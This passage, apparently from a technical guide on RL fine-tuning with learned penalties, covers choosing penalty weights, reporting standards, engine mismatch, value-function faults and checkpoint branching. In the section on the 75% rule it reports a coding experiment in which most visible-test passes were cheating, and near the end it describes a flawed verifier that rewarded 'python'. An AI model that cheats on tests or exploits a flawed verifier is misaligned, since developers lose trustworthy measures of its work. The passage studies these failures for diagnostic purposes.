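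The same design can be used to test penalties, but its reassuring result may not hold for them. The weak tests accepted bad programs, and the study had no penalty that could favour an empty answer. With five seeds per group, it would also have had about a one-in-three chance ($0.8^5$) of missing a collapse that affects one run in five.

### Finding the highest safe weight

A sweep of fixed weights can locate the point at which a penalty starts to damage task performance. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) used such a sweep to set an upper bound on a multiplier, trying weights of 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 in simulated navigation and movement tasks. They set the bound at the largest weight up to which the average return stayed above 75% of its value with no penalty. The bound was 1 in one environment, 10 in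 two and 30 in the other two, which shows that a weight transfers poorly between tasks.

Kwon and colleagues used a second rule to choose a single fixed weight. Among the weights up to the bound, they kept those whose return was no more than two standard errors below the return without a penalty, then chose the one that broke the cost limit least often. In one environment no weight qualified, so they used the one that came closest.

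A penalty that only affects the choices of a finished policy can be tested at a new weight without training, but one used in fine-tuning needs a new run for each weight, and several seeds if collapse is possible. To get a rough preview from the closed-form policy, a developer can sample many responses from the reference model, score them once, and reweight them by $\exp((R-\lambda\psi)/\beta)$ for any $\lambda$. If refusals dominate the reweighted sample, $\lambda$ is probably too high. The preview becomes unreliable when a few responses carry nearly all the probability, and it can't detect problems that arise from training itself.

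The result of the 75% rule also depends on which reward the developer measures. In the coding experiment by Jiang and colleagues, without a penalty, about 45% of attempts passed the visible tests, but most of those passes were cheating. With the activation critic at a weight of 10, only about 28% passed, or 63% of the earlier figure, so that weight would fail the rule even though honest passes had more than tripled. When cheating can inflate the task reward, the developer should apply the threshold to the gold reward and compare it with the best result at any lower weight.

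### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a list of what studies of flawed verifiers should report. The last column adapts it to penalties.

| Topic | What the protocol asks for | What a penalty adds |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Model or program, version, settings, coverage, and the separate grader used for evaluation | Penalty weight, KL weight, thresholds and normalisation |
| Errors | Both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end, their structure, adversarial tests, and the share of invalid responses | Error rates on refusals, and average scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts |
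| Training | Gold reward beside training reward, best and final checkpoints, results with one and several attempts, and variation across seeds | Refusal rate, and the number of runs that collapsed |
| Evaluation | More than one model family, comparisons with random and format-only rewards, recent test problems, and results by category | Runs with zero weight, a perfect critic and a shuffled penalty |
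| Rewards without reference labels | Accuracy of the rewards themselves against gold labels | The same for a critic trained on its own verdicts |
| Data | Checked labels, filtered training examples, and published verdicts and code | The critic's scores for every training response |

The number of collapsed runs should be reported separately because an average can hide it. If four runs reach a gold reward of 0.9 and one collapses to 0, the average is 0.72, the same as if all five had reached 0.72.

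### Ruling out a mismatch between engines

Large training systems often use one program to generate responses and another to calculate the updates. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical model parameters, because they round numbers differently. PPO and GRPO depend on ratios of these probabilities, so small differences can distort the updates.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Ring-Zero* that a mismatch between the training and sampling programs can cause a collapse that closely resembles one caused by a penalty. They trained a 104-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with rewards for correct answers and correct format but no learned penalty. With the standard ratio, training collapsed within about 800 steps. The gap between the two programs' log-probabilities grew sharply, entropy fell to zero and the reward plummeted. Restricting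 extreme ratios delayed the failure until about step 2,700. Training stayed stable when the ratio accounted for the mismatch by comparing the current probability in the training program with the original probability in the sampling program.

The log-probability gap is easy to record, and it should also appear in runs with zero penalty weight if the mismatch alone causes the instability. Tang and colleagues also reduced the gap by using 32-bit precision in two sensitive parts of the network, the attention softmax and the output layer. If training still collapses when the gap is near zero, the mismatch isn't the cause.

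Strengthening the KL penalty doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because it could fix either problem. In Tang and colleagues' runs, training was stable with a KL penalty, but without one the gap grew until the reward crashed. A stronger KL penalty also reduces the influence of a critic's errors.

The two causes may also interact. Tang and colleagues found that the mismatch does more damage when training amplifies unlikely tokens. A heavy penalty might amplify them by pushing the policy away from its usual responses. The laboratory can check by repeating the comparison between weights of 1 and 10 with the ratio corrected. If the difference disappears, the heavier weight was destabilising training through the mismatch.

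### Ruling out a faulty value function

A faulty value function can also destabilise PPO. Zhou and colleagues found two ways this can happen.

Responses that reach the length limit before they finish have unreliable rewards, so developers often leave them out of training. If both the policy and the value function ignore them, the policy learns to maximise the average reward of only the responses it finishes. Suppose one policy finishes every answer and earns 0.6 on average, while another finishes 10% and earns 0.8 on those and nothing on the rest. The second looks better by this measure, although its overall average is 0.08. In one experiment, the share of unfinished responses approached 100% while the reward for finished ones rose. Leaving unfinished responses out of the policy's updates but keeping them for the value function worked better.

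The other problem is noise. For a given prompt, the average squared size of the value function's gradient is proportional to

$$\big(V - \mathbb{E}[S]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(S),$$

where $V$ is its prediction and $S$ is the return. As the predictions improve, the variance dominates, so prompts with unpredictable returns have the most influence. Zhou and colleagues reduced this effect by dividing each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its returns.

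A heavy penalty could cause this kind of noise. In the example with a weight of 5, the penalty makes the variance of the return ten times as large. Over-weighting may therefore destabilise training by making the value function less accurate, in which case a poor value function is not a separate cause.

It helps to measure the share of unfinished responses, the size of the value function's gradient before clipping, and the explained variance, $1-\mathrm{Var}(S-V)/\mathrm{Var}(S)$. Explained variance is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant. But a high value can be a bad sign. For one method that Zhou and colleagues tested, it approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed, perhaps because the returns had become easy to predict.

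Repeating the run with an algorithm that has no value function is a more direct test. GRPO is a good choice if it only subtracts the group's mean reward, because also dividing by the group's standard deviation would introduce the normalisation problem. If the same penalty still causes a collapse, the collapse doesn't require a faulty value function.

### Restarting from before the collapse

When a full experiment would take too many resources, a developer can save a checkpoint from before the decline and continue training from it in several branches. One branch changes nothing, another sets the penalty weight to zero, a third uses exact labels, and a fourth corrects the ratio between engines. Each branch needs several seeds, and results from one checkpoint may not apply to other runs.

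The branches have to start early because, as Wang's household-task experiments showed, a collapsed policy may not recover even after the cause is gone.

The branches also need to replace the critic completely, because a branch with only occasional exact labels can fail even when the critic's errors are the whole cause of the instability. Egashira and colleagues alternated a flawed verifier with an exact one. When they used the exact verifier on one step in ten, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. When the flawed verifier rewarded "python", training still collapsed at that rate, and the exact verifier had to score every second step to prevent it.
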